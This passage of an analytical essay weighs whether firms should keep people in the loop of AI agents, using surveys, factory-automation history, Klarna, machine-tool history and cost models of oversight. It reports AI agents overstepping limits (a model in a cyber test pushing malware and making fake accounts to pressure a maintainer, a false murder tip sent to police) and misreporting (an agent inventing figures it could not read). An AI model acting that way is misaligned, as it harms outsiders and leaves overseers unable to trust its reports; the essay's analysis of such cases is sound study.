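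KPMG's surveys of large US companies suggest a slower change. In its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026), 43% of leaders said they had identified high-risk uses where agents may not make decisions autonomously. In the third-quarter survey, the figure was 49%. Chance alone could easily produce a six-point difference if both surveys were about the same size as KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026), which had 204 respondents.

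KPMG also asked whether a person validates agents' outputs without overseeing each action. The share taking this approach rose from 25% to 42% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025), then reached 57% in early 2026 and fell to 52% in the second quarter.

The press article *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports a much larger swing, from 22% to 67% in a single quarter, in the share of technology firms barring autonomous decisions in high-risk uses. But KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) already put the share at about 64%, and the 22% figure doesn't appear in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q2 2026* (2026), which had 100 respondents. If the 22% is real, most of the jump was probably a rebound from one unusually low quarter.

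Surveys also disagree about whether firms are too careful. In an IBM survey of 1,667 executives, 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). But EY (2026) concludes that firms are deploying autonomous systems faster than their controls can keep up. EY, KPMG and IBM all sell AI governance services, so they have an interest in finding problems with how firms govern AI.

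These surveys show that many large firms vary the level of autonomy with the risk of the task. None of them measured what the limits cost or what harm they prevented, so they can't show that the firms chose well.

### Factories that brought people back

General Motors had similar trouble with automation in the 1980s, when it spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and machinery. Its showcase, the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, opened in 1985 with about 260 robots, some of which reportedly painted each other instead of the cars. The plant ran far below its planned speed for months. GM had connected many unproven machines in one system, so a fault in one could stop the others. Its workers also had little experience fixing them.

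GM's joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, did much better with fewer robots. It hired most of its workers from a GM plant that had closed there and trained them in Toyota's methods. Researchers at MIT found in 1987 that the joint venture needed 19 hours to assemble a car, compared with 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Framingham wasn't one of GM's robot showcases, so this is more evidence for Toyota's methods than against robots.

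One of those methods is *jidoka*, often translated as "automation with a human touch". A machine stops itself when something goes wrong, and a worker finds out why and fixes the cause. This is a form of escalation, but the worker is also expected to improve the process so that the fault doesn't come back.

Toyota made a milder version of GM's mistake around 1990, when it automated much of the final assembly on a new line at its Tahara plant. The equipment was expensive and hard for workers to improve, and Toyota used less automation in the assembly plants that followed. In the 2010s, it had some employees forge crankshafts by hand so they would understand the process well enough to improve the machines. Toyota credited this with a much shorter production line and about 10% less wasted material.

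Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and built the Model 3 there. It planned a line with very little human labour that would make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but it made only about 2,400 in the whole final quarter. Tesla tore out a complex network of conveyors that didn't work and added a line in a tent where people did much of the assembly. It reached 5,000 a week at the end of June 2018. Elon Musk wrote that "humans are underrated" and called the excessive automation his own mistake.

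One of Tesla's failed robots struggled to pick up the fluffy fibreglass mats it was supposed to place on battery packs. The mats were meant to reduce noise, but Tesla tested cars with and without them, found no difference, and removed them. A better robot would have kept placing unnecessary mats. The problem was in the instructions, and Tesla discovered it only because the robot's failure made someone question them.

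None of these companies gave up on automation. GM reopened the Hamtramck plant in 2021 to build electric trucks, and uses many robots there. *Jidoka* remains central to Toyota's production system. Tesla now casts large sections of some cars' bodies in one piece, which leaves fewer parts for robots to join. Car plants generally use robots for most of the welding and painting, but people still do much of the final assembly, where parts bend and models vary.

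### Klarna's customer service

The best-known recent case is the Swedish payments company Klarna. In early 2024, Klarna said its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Many accounts exaggerate this reversal.

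Chum (2026) concludes in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 workers") that Klarna still needed experts for complicated cases. The 700 in the title was Klarna's estimate of how many workers' worth of work the assistant did, not a count of layoffs. Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026) reports that total headcount did fall by about 40%, which Siemiatkowski attributed partly to AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze.

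Klarna brought people back for the cases where customers need them, but it also kept expanding what it automates. By late 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release from November 17, announced another assistant, which can find a product, buy it and arrange returns. Only a small group of early users has access so far, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026).

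### Exceptions that agents can handle

Supporters of full autonomy can object that these failures have little to do with modern agents. A 1980s robot repeated a fixed movement and failed if a part was out of place. A general-purpose agent can read an unusual email, look up the relevant policy and try another method if the first one fails, even if no one has written a rule for that case.

In the refund example, suppose an agent correctly settles 80% of the 1,000 unusual requests and passes the rest to a person. The cost of human work on these requests falls from $10,000 a year to $2,000, and people see only 2% of all requests. The firm might do even better by letting the agent handle everything. If the agent gets half of the remaining 200 requests wrong and each mistake costs less than $20, accepting the mistakes is cheaper than paying a person $10 per request to avoid them.

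This assumes that the agent knows which requests it can't settle. A broken robot usually stops the line, so everyone knows about the problem. An agent may finish the task anyway, like the one in the freelancing study that couldn't read the scanned bills and made up the numbers. For a firm that relies on escalation, an agent that handles 80% of exceptions and reports the rest can be worth more than one that handles 90% and hides its failures.

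Software is also much easier to correct than a factory. A firm can restore an agent's previous instructions in minutes and return a queue to human staff almost as quickly, provided it still employs people who know the work. It can therefore try full autonomy on reversible tasks and undo the change if quality drops. GM's experience is a poor guide here because much of its loss came from equipment it couldn't easily change, including robots it couldn't return.

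The lessons from Toyota and Tesla apply better. Retraining doesn't help until somebody notices that the work is going wrong or that a requirement makes no sense. Customers will report some failures, such as a refund that never arrives, but not a refund that was too generous, so a firm needs to audit some of the cases its agents settle alone.

Firms can also give agents more of the information that people now have only in their heads, for example by recording calls and writing down the reasons for past decisions. This would remove many of the questions agents ask today, but not those about choices that nobody has made yet, such as whether a client would prefer a cheaper product or an earlier launch. The agent can predict the client's answer, which is good enough for small decisions. When the decision is large, asking the client takes a few minutes, while a wrong guess could waste months of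 work.

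## Whether the push toward autonomy is engineering ideology

General Motors and Tesla both automated more than their results justified. Some historians and economists think such mistakes happen because developers measure progress by how little a system depends on people, and so pursue autonomy even when costs and results don't justify it.

The push toward autonomy is ideological only if developers hold autonomy as an ideal and that ideal leads them to automate more than is profitable. A developer can want machines that need no human help and still build only what is profitable, and a firm can automate too much for other reasons, such as a subsidy or a bad forecast.

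### How machine tools became automatic

The most detailed case for the charge comes from the historian David Noble, who studied machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. Until the 1940s, skilled machinists guided most of this cutting themselves. Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, describes two ways in which engineers then automated it:

- With **record-playback**, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape produced copies.
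- With **numerical control**, a programmer in an office turned the drawing of a part into coded instructions, so nobody had to show the machine what to do.

General Electric had a working record-playback system by 1947. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about as good as the template-copying machines then on sale. But according to Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), GE sold only one, which soon ran on a form of numerical control.

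Numerical control had a much richer backer, the US Air Force, which spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. Until 1953, only one toolmaker was interested enough to invest its own money. Then the Air Force agreed to buy over 100 of the machines for its contractors and to pay for installation and maintenance. Toolmakers' research spending grew eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

Noble thinks money was only part of the reason. In his account, engineers saw numerical control as a step towards the automatic factory and thought of human judgment mainly as a source of error. Managers wanted to take control of production away from machinists, and GE began its project soon after losing a bitter strike. One visitor to GE's demonstrations said he wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". Noble also asked two managers in Connecticut why machine operators couldn't write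 the simpler programs themselves. They gave technical reasons until they ran out, and then one admitted that management didn't want operators to do it.

His interviews also turned up more ordinary reasons. The Air Force wanted parts that required cutting along four or five axes at once, which neither a machinist nor a recording of a machinist's movements could do. GE's system introduced small errors both in recording and in playback. GE's own manufacturing staff thought the system, with its some 200 electronic tubes, was too complex for a factory. GE also offered it only to toolmakers, whose existing designs it threatened to make obsolete, and never to the small workshops that might have wanted it.

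Managers' wish for control may not have been ideological either. Machinists often held back output to protect their piece rates and make the work last, so a manager who set the speed of the machine could get more parts out of it. Noble rejects the idea that control is only a means to profit, but he grants that seeking control and seeking profit can look the same on a balance sheet.

#### After the subsidies

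What happened once users had to pay for numerical control themselves is more revealing. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) agrees with Noble about the early years. The first machines were too expensive to be commercially viable, partly because of what the Air Force wanted and partly because of what the scientists preferred. Most early buyers were aircraft makers, many with contracts under which the government covered their costs and added a profit.

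In the 1960s, Japanese toolmakers developed cheaper designs, with government support, by leaving out position sensors. The machines were less precise but good enough for most factories. By 1981, Japan had more than 60% of the world market for computer-controlled lathes and the United States had 10%. Between 1970 and 2010, the industries most exposed to the technology raised labour productivity and employed fewer production workers.

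American engineers probably built more than most factories needed while the Air Force was paying, but moving the instructions into software turned out to be a good investment. Record-playback never got comparable funding, so this doesn't prove it would have lost a fair contest. A version of it survives in industrial robotics, where workers program many robots by guiding the arm through its task.

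Small firms also came to use numerical control. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the head of a toolmaking company claimed that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where experienced machinists still controlled the process. The journalist James Fallows, who had found Noble's book partly "masterful" and partly "overstated", replied with survey data showing that plants with more than 100 workers had 60% of these machines and 60% of all machine tools. Smaller plants had therefore adopted the technology just as fully by then.

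Whatever its designers intended, numerical control also did not reliably remove the need for skill, and many factories still needed people who understood the work. In 1986, Maryellen Kelley reviewed case studies from several countries and found neither an overriding pattern of deskilling nor much sign of a general rise in skill. In *Automation and skill* (1987), Adler thought the newest research pointed towards a rise.

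### Vehicles with nobody at the wheel

David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, makes a similar case about vehicles in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. A review of the book quotes his description of a "myth of linear progress", in which technology moves from direct human control to remote control and then to full autonomy.

MIT News' *Robots and us* summarises several of his examples. NASA's engineers first expected the Apollo missions to be fully automated, with the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts handled the moon landings with the computer's help. Engineers also expected submersibles to explore the sea floor alone, but found them more useful when they could communicate with people, even a little. Airliners can land themselves in some conditions, yet their pilots constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

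In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, Mindell adds that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than NASA's mainly because Soviet computers were less advanced. Better computers let NASA give its astronauts a more useful role. He concludes that the most automated technology isn't necessarily the most advanced.

He also predicted that fully driverless vehicles would operate only in niches such as college campuses, military bases and Disney World. But by September 2026, Waymo's driverless service was open in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

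Mindell was right that people would remain somewhere in the network, since Waymo still relies on remote assistants. But if that makes full autonomy a myth, it is hard to think of a system that could prove him wrong. For comparing costs, a ride counts as fully autonomous if the car never uses anyone's advice.

Mindell's cases also pose a selection problem, because people stayed in all of them. Lifts and telephone exchanges once needed human operators too, and almost none do today.

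In 2013 Google, where Waymo began, tried the middle course that Mindell recommends by letting employees use a car that drove itself on motorways while they supervised. Waymo's chief executive later told reporters that some had napped or put on make-up while travelling at speed. Google dropped the system and concentrated on cars that needed no driver. Whatever its engineers believed about progress, they had good evidence that a supervising driver was a poor safety check.

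### Good for the firm, bad for everyone else

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson attributes the push toward automation to both beliefs and incentives. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that technologists, executives and policymakers have "excess incentives" to automate work rather than augment it. By augmentation, he means using AI to help people do new things. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, which made imitating people a goal of AI research. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, he calls the automation of human intelligence a "powerful and evocative vision" but a very limiting one.

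Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technology tends to follow the vision of whoever has the power to direct it. They think the AI industry focuses too much on matching human abilities and too little on being useful to people. They warn especially about "so-so automation", which replaces workers while barely raising productivity. Self-checkout machines are a common example, because customers do the scanning.

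Suppose a machine costs $98 and replaces $100 of labour. The firm gains $2, while the worker may lose most of the $100 if similar jobs are hard to find. Society may well be worse off, but the firm hasn't made a mistake and doesn't need an ideology to buy the machine. Much of what Acemoglu and Johnson object to is automation of this kind, which is profitable for the firm because others bear part of the cost. That objection is different from the charge that engineers pursue autonomy out of ideology.

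Other economists doubt that anyone can sort technologies into good and bad kinds in advance. In a 2023 reply to Brynjolfsson and others, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb pointed out that automating one person's task can augment someone else. A tool designed to replace a skill may therefore help people who lack it. Satellite navigation, for example, automated the route-finding that London's taxi drivers had spent years learning, and let many people without that knowledge drive for a living.

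### What AI developers say and measure

AI developers talk about autonomy as a goal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition fits the charge of ideology, since it puts "highly autonomous" first, but it fits a commercial explanation just as well, because people are currently paid to do most economically valuable work.

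*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that many researchers and companies have an "autonomy-first" mindset that treats reducing human involvement as good in itself. It argues that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before pursuing full autonomy, and should judge progress by how well AI works with people. Its reasons are mostly familiar, such as made-up facts and vague instructions, but it also cites the legal difficulty of deciding who is responsible when an agent does harm.

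The paper argues for its position but doesn't measure how common the mindset is. One of its examples of an autonomous agent is GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer usually accepts or rejects. People evidently call products "autonomous" even when a person stays involved, so the industry's language is weak evidence of what it builds.

#### Tests that leave people out

Benchmarks are better evidence, because developers compete to score well on them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, observe that researchers usually call a problem solved when an AI system working alone beats people working alone. They argue that this steers developers towards replacing people. A model gets no credit on such a test for asking a good question, admitting it is unsure or helping its user learn.

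In an earlier paper, Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson made a similar argument for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Yi and colleagues cite that paper as background to their benchmark of freelance jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that the most accurate model isn't always the best teammate. People have to know when to trust a system, and a slightly less accurate one can be easier to predict. A developer who tests models only for solo accuracy could therefore pick the wrong one for working with people.

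But developers may test agents alone for practical rather than ideological reasons. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version has raised the success rate from 50% to 55%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 1,570 independent attempts by each version. If an attempt costs $2, the comparison costs about $6,300. If each attempt also takes an hour of a participant's time at $60, wages add almost $190,000. The participants also can't repeat the same tasks for the next version, because they have already seen them.

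Kulveit and colleagues accept that solo tests are cheaper and faster, and don't want to abolish them. They suggest using solo tests for basic screening, simulated users during development, and real people shortly before release. Simulated users are a compromise, since they probably don't get tired or make biased judgments the way real people do.

Cost can't be the whole explanation, because developers pay for tests with people when they want to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues note that these are tests of a person and an AI working together. Developers have a strong reason to run them, because the results can affect whether a model is judged safe to release. They have less reason to find out whether an accountant with AI does better than the AI alone.

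It is also uncertain how much benchmarks shape products. Few benchmarks reward an agent for stopping to ask its users questions, but Claude Code does so anyway, presumably because customers don't like paying for the wrong work.

### Why incentives might be enough

The best-known argument that nobody needs an ideology to build agents is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. It responds to the proposal that developers should build only "tool AIs", which give answers and leave every action to a person. Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents:

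1. A person who must approve and carry out every action slows the system down, so agents win wherever speed or volume matters.
2. Agents also learn better, because they can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and what to compute next.
3. Agents therefore become better even at answering questions, and anyone who sticks to tools falls behind.

Much of this has come true. Developers now train their leading models partly by letting them act and rewarding good results, and coding assistants that once completed lines of code can work for hours.

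But Branwen is arguing against systems in which a person carries out every action. An agent can get most of the learning benefits in a test environment, where its mistakes do little harm. One approval at the end of a ten-hour run also adds little delay. So the argument explains why tools turn into agents much better than it explains why a firm would remove the last human check.

#### The size of the wage bill

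Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, openly aims to automate all work. It gives the size of the market as a reason. Workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide.

An AI system that replaces workers can be worth far more than one that assists them. If a firm's staff earn $60 million a year, an assistant that saves them 20% of their time is worth at most $12 million in saved wages. A system that does 95% of the work is worth up to $57 million.

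But going from 95% to 100% adds only $3 million. The wage bill gives a firm a strong incentive to automate most of the work but a weak one to remove the last few people, unless those people delay the rest of the work or a competitor can undercut the firm by doing without them. Waymo had already saved most of its driving labour while still using remote assistants.

In its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize also argues that full automation is inevitable, because AI that replaces people will outcompete AI that assists them. The company sells training environments for AI agents, so it gains if others agree. Noble spent much of his career attacking this kind of claim, which he called technological determinism. He thought that people who describe a technology as inevitable are usually hiding someone's choice. Mechanize's argument shows how hard it is to separate economic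 from ideological explanations for the push toward autonomy, since it starts from incentives and reaches a conclusion that sounds like ideology.

#### Investors and taxes

Investors can reward the appearance of autonomy as well as actual autonomy. Cognitive World's *The Future of Self-Driving Cars and Robotaxis* quotes an observer who says that companies long avoided mentioning the remote help their cars received because the "illusion of complete autonomy" attracted venture capital. It also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says that the financial appeal of robotaxis was having no driver to pay, and that remote assistance reduces that advantage.

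Backing full autonomy can be rational even if it will probably fail. Suppose one start-up has a 5% chance of being worth $1 trillion and another has a 50% chance of being worth $20 billion. The first is worth $50 billion on average and the second $10 billion. An investor who spreads money over many companies should prefer bets like the first, although 19 out of 20 will look like overreach afterwards.

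Tax rules also favour machines. The blog article *AI and Society* describes an example from Brynjolfsson in which two firms each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with 1,000 employees and the other with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first firm and its workers pay payroll and income taxes.

For an American employer, the most direct effect is a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so software can cost up to 7.65% more than the wages it replaces and still be cheaper. The total tax gap is larger. In 2020, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5% and, after the 2017 tax reform, equipment and software at only about 5%. This gap could easily tip a close decision, but it wouldn't make a sensible firm drop a reviewer who prevents losses of several times her pay.

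### Telling ideology from incentives

Since developers' own statements fit both explanations, their behaviour is a better guide. The two explanations predict different things:

| Test | If ideology drives the push | If incentives drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Do people spending their own money buy more autonomy than results justify? | Yes, often | Rarely, and not for long |
| Do designs change when evidence goes against them? | Late or never | Yes, once the losses reach whoever decides |
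| Does autonomy depend on what a mistake would cost? | Hardly | Yes, if the firm bears the cost |

#### Whose money?

Early numerical control fits the ideological explanation best, because most of its buyers were spending public money. Eric Leaver, a Canadian inventor with less money, chose differently. He co-wrote "Machines Without Men", a 1946 magazine article that inspired GE's engineers. His own small company, founded in 1945 with $10,000, built a record-playback system. According to his co-author, he had also tried numerical control but rejected it as too expensive and complex. So although he had publicly called for factories without workers, he still relied on a machinist when he had to pay for the machine himself. He is only one inventor, though, and his system didn't succeed commercially.

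This test is hard to apply to AI developers because much of the money they spend comes from investors. Their customers are a better guide, since they pay for the agents and bear at least some of the losses. Customers haven't rushed to remove people. Most tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared to involve a person, and many large firms bar agents from making high-risk decisions alone. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Anthropic's usage figures, in which 52% of tasks are classed as augmenting people, up from 47% in 2025. The classification is automatic and covers one company, but that share should have fallen if an ideology of autonomy were spreading.

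Some customers do choose a lot of autonomy, but the programmers who switched off Claude Code's approval prompts probably gave up little protection.

#### What happens after bad results?

Toyota, Tesla and Klarna brought people back after automation worked less well than they expected, while Google and Anthropic reduced the human role after finding that people supervised badly. A firm committed to autonomy for its own sake would not have brought people back.

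The record also suggests that firms learned slowly. Tesla planned its heavily automated line some 30 years after General Motors' trouble at Hamtramck, and changed course only after its own failure. Belief in automation probably affects what engineers try first, even when costs determine what firms keep.

Firms may also never collect the evidence. Noble found that they rarely check whether a machine they bought has paid for itself, because nobody wants to document their own error. A firm that replaces its reviewers with an agent can likewise fail to learn whether the change paid off if it records the wages it saved but not the errors that got through.

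#### How far each explanation gets

Incentives explain most of what AI companies are doing, including the move from tools to agents and the pursuit of very high automation rates. They also explain why many customers adjust autonomy to risk. Incentives would probably produce much the same push toward autonomy even if no engineer had ever wanted to build an automatic factory.

Ideology explains less of the push toward autonomy, but it still matters where feedback is weak. It is most plausible as an explanation when somebody else pays for development, when a firm plans a new system without looking at earlier failures, and when researchers keep using tests of AI working alone for decisions that depend on how people and AI perform together. Better evidence could change what developers do in all of these cases.

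Better evidence won't help when the firm has calculated correctly and other people bear the loss. In the earlier example, a $5 review prevented $8 of harm, but only $3.20 of that harm would have fallen on the firm, so even an engineer with no ideology would drop the review.

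## When profit and safety both favour keeping people involved

Whether profit and safety favour the same design depends on who pays when an agent gets something wrong.

The loss from an error, L, has two parts. The firm bears L_F, through refunds, repairs, fines and lost customers, and everyone else bears L_O. With p as the error rate, q as the catch rate and c as the cost of a check, the firm gains from the check when

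**p × q × L_F > c**

and society as a whole gains when

**p × q × (L_F + L_O) > c**

A check that meets only the second condition is worth having, but a firm that follows its own interest will drop it.

### A check that doesn't pay for itself

Suppose a company uses an agent to write reports for landlords on would-be tenants. In 1% of reports, the agent attributes someone else's eviction to the applicant. Each error costs the applicant $3,000 in higher rent and lost time, and costs the company $400 on average in complaints and settlements. A reviewer costs $6 per report and catches 70% of the errors.

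| Average cost per report | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Review | $6.00 | $0 |
| Errors, paid by the company | $1.20 | $4.00 |
| Errors, paid by applicants | $9.00 | $30.00 |
| Total | $16.20 | $34.00 |

Dropping the review saves the company $3.20 per report but costs applicants $21. Over 100,000 reports, the company gains $320,000 and applicants lose $2.1 million.

The company doesn't have to bear the whole loss to make the right choice. It would keep the review if each error cost it more than about $860, a quarter of the total.

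The same reasoning applies to the level of automation in a whole system. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* writes the total cost per decision as

**TC(A) = C_auto(A) + C_oversight(A) + P(F) × P(H | F, A) × S**

A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The first two terms are the costs of running the system and overseeing it. P(F) is the chance of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at that level, and S is the average severity of the harm. The cheapest level is where the saving from slightly more automation equals the extra harm it causes.

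A firm that counts only its own share of S will choose too much automation. Suppose failures occur in 1% of decisions and do $1,000 of harm on average when nobody stops them. Oversight costs $12 per decision at A = 0 and falls linearly to zero at A = 1, and the chance that a failure leads to harm is A². The total cost per decision, in dollars, is then 12(1 − A) + 10A², which is lowest at A = 0.6. If the firm bears only half of the harm, it minimises 12(1 − A) + 5A², and its cheapest choice is full automation, A = 1.

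The paper's own example, also with invented numbers, is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month, 3% of which go wrong. Human review cuts the share of failures that cause harm from 85% to 15%, preventing 21 harmful failures a month. At $50,000 each, this saves $1.05 million for $100,000 in staff costs.

That $50,000 includes fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation, but not what a wrongly rejected borrower loses. The lender incurs these costs only if someone notices the failure. Review saves the lender money only if a harmful failure costs it more than about $4,760 on average. If only one failure in 20 were noticed, the average cost would be $2,500, and the lender would be better off financially without its reviewers.

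### Four combinations

Profit favours a person if having one raises revenue or reduces the firm's own losses by more than the person costs. Safety favours a person if the harm prevented, whoever would have suffered it, is worth more than the cost. This gives four combinations:

| | Safety favours a person | Safety doesn't favour a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit favours a person** | Costly, irreversible errors that the firm pays for and a reviewer can catch | Customers want a person, or a nominal reviewer takes the blame |
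| **Profit doesn't favour a person** | Errors that mostly harm others, and rare disasters | Cheap, reversible work, or reviewers who make the results worse |

#### A firm that paid for its own error

The American trading firm Knight Capital had good reason to keep a person involved, for both profit and safety. On August 1, 2012, it launched new trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The software wasn't an AI agent, but it placed orders without human approval. It lost $440 million in 45 minutes, nearly all of Knight's capital, and another firm later acquired the company.

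According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody else checked the work. If a second technician's check had cost $100, it would have been worth paying for even with only a one in 4.4 million chance of preventing the loss.

A person could not have approved each order but could have halted trading sooner. If the losses came at a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. *Quantifying Automation Risk* estimates that better oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million and better testing would have cut it to $45 million. These estimates depend on a 98% chance of failure, which the paper derived from this one loss, so they are weak evidence about which remedy was better.

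#### Costs that landed on strangers

Two sets of incidents reported in October 2026 show that an agent's errors can affect people who had no part in deciding to run it. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that nine of the 43 runs affected real people or organisations.

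AISI says no real-world harm resulted. But SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how a student at the University of Texas at Dallas spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. Outsiders therefore had to do part of the review work as well as bear the risk.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its models taking unintended actions on outside websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

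Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, and both organisations had to investigate and lost some reputation. Most of these runs were tests rather than commercial work, but a firm that sends thousands of unreviewed messages to strangers could cause them the same kind of harm without hearing about it.

Rare disasters also make profit and safety diverge, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose each task has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 per task, but a firm worth $1 billion bears only $1 of it. A check that costs $5 and halves the risk is therefore worth $50 to society but only 50 cents to the firm.

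#### A person who takes the blame

A firm can gain from having a person involved even if that person prevents little harm. Klarna's promise that customers can always reach a human appeals to people who prefer one, even if its AI assistant would have given them the same answer.

A person can also protect the firm from blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and the National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company's oversight of its drivers. But prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the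 blame when an automated system fails.

The Uber case only partly fits this combination, because an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash and Uber paid a settlement to the victim's family. Still, a firm that expects its reviewers to take the blame has less reason to make sure they can do the job.

#### Work that needs nobody

Email spam filters are fully autonomous, and almost nobody would want a person to approve each decision. Mistakes usually do little harm, the user can recover a message from the spam folder, and a reviewer would have to read everyone's email.

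Keeping a person involved can also be a poor choice when the stakes are high. In the X-ray data described earlier, radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did worse on heart and chest conditions than the AI alone. Paying for that review would have made the diagnoses more expensive and less accurate.

### The safety case against full autonomy

Some researchers think the risks to people are serious enough to rule out full autonomy altogether. Two of the authors who later blamed badly designed checkpoints for poor oversight had already made this case in a paper with other colleagues. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, collected claims about agents from research, marketing and news. They sorted these under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how the risks and benefits change as autonomy increases. Their argument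 about safety runs roughly as follows:

1. The more control a user gives up, the more an agent can do outside the limits that people have set.
2. Actions that are harmless one at a time can combine into harm that nobody foresaw.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code may get around a safeguard, and an attacker who hijacks it can do more damage.
4. People come to trust a system that is usually right, so they are less likely to notice when it is wrong.
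5. Agents over which people keep some control offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

A false alarm around 1980 illustrates the danger of relying on computers alone. American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

The example supports human control over decisions with an enormous L. But the people in it could compare independent sources of evidence. Someone who sees only an agent's own account of its work has much less evidence, so the example is weak evidence about whether ordinary reviewers would catch errors.

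Mitchell and colleagues answer those who see no useful distinction between levels of agent by arguing that the lack of one has caused confusion and that the top level is especially dangerous. They also argue that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems, in response to claims that fully autonomous AI could offset human error, help solve problems such as climate change and bring large economic gains.

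The paper's conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is the weakest part of its argument. It lists efficiency and assistance as benefits that can grow with autonomy, and removing a reviewer who catches almost no errors saves money. The paper also shows how autonomy could raise risk but doesn't measure by how much, so it can't establish that the extra risk always outweighs the savings.

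Their definition also limits what we can conclude about the choice between full autonomy and checkpoints. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. A coding agent might meet that definition even if a person reviews its work before release, while an agent that sends payments through a fixed tool wouldn't, even if nobody approves the payments.

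Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion, but they define full autonomy as AI's ability to develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The first risk they discuss is a threat to humanity's existence. They also reject putting a time limit on their position, because they think some of their arguments will always hold. Under the break-even rule, the answer can change, because a check stops being worthwhile once p × L is small enough. But for an error that could kill millions of people, p would have to be extraordinarily small, and nobody could measure it by waiting for failures.

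### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

The gap between profit and safety could widen as AI improves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly while the cost of verifying it isn't. In their model,

**cost to automate = i / K**

**cost to verify = w × t / S**

Here i is the difficulty of the task, K is the computing power and knowledge available, w is the wage of the person who verifies the work, and S is the stock of human experience (earlier it stood for severity). The time until it becomes clear whether the work was right is t, which is milliseconds for a typing error in code and years for an investment.

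A firm automates a task when that costs less than a worker's wage. It verifies the result when that costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend. The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

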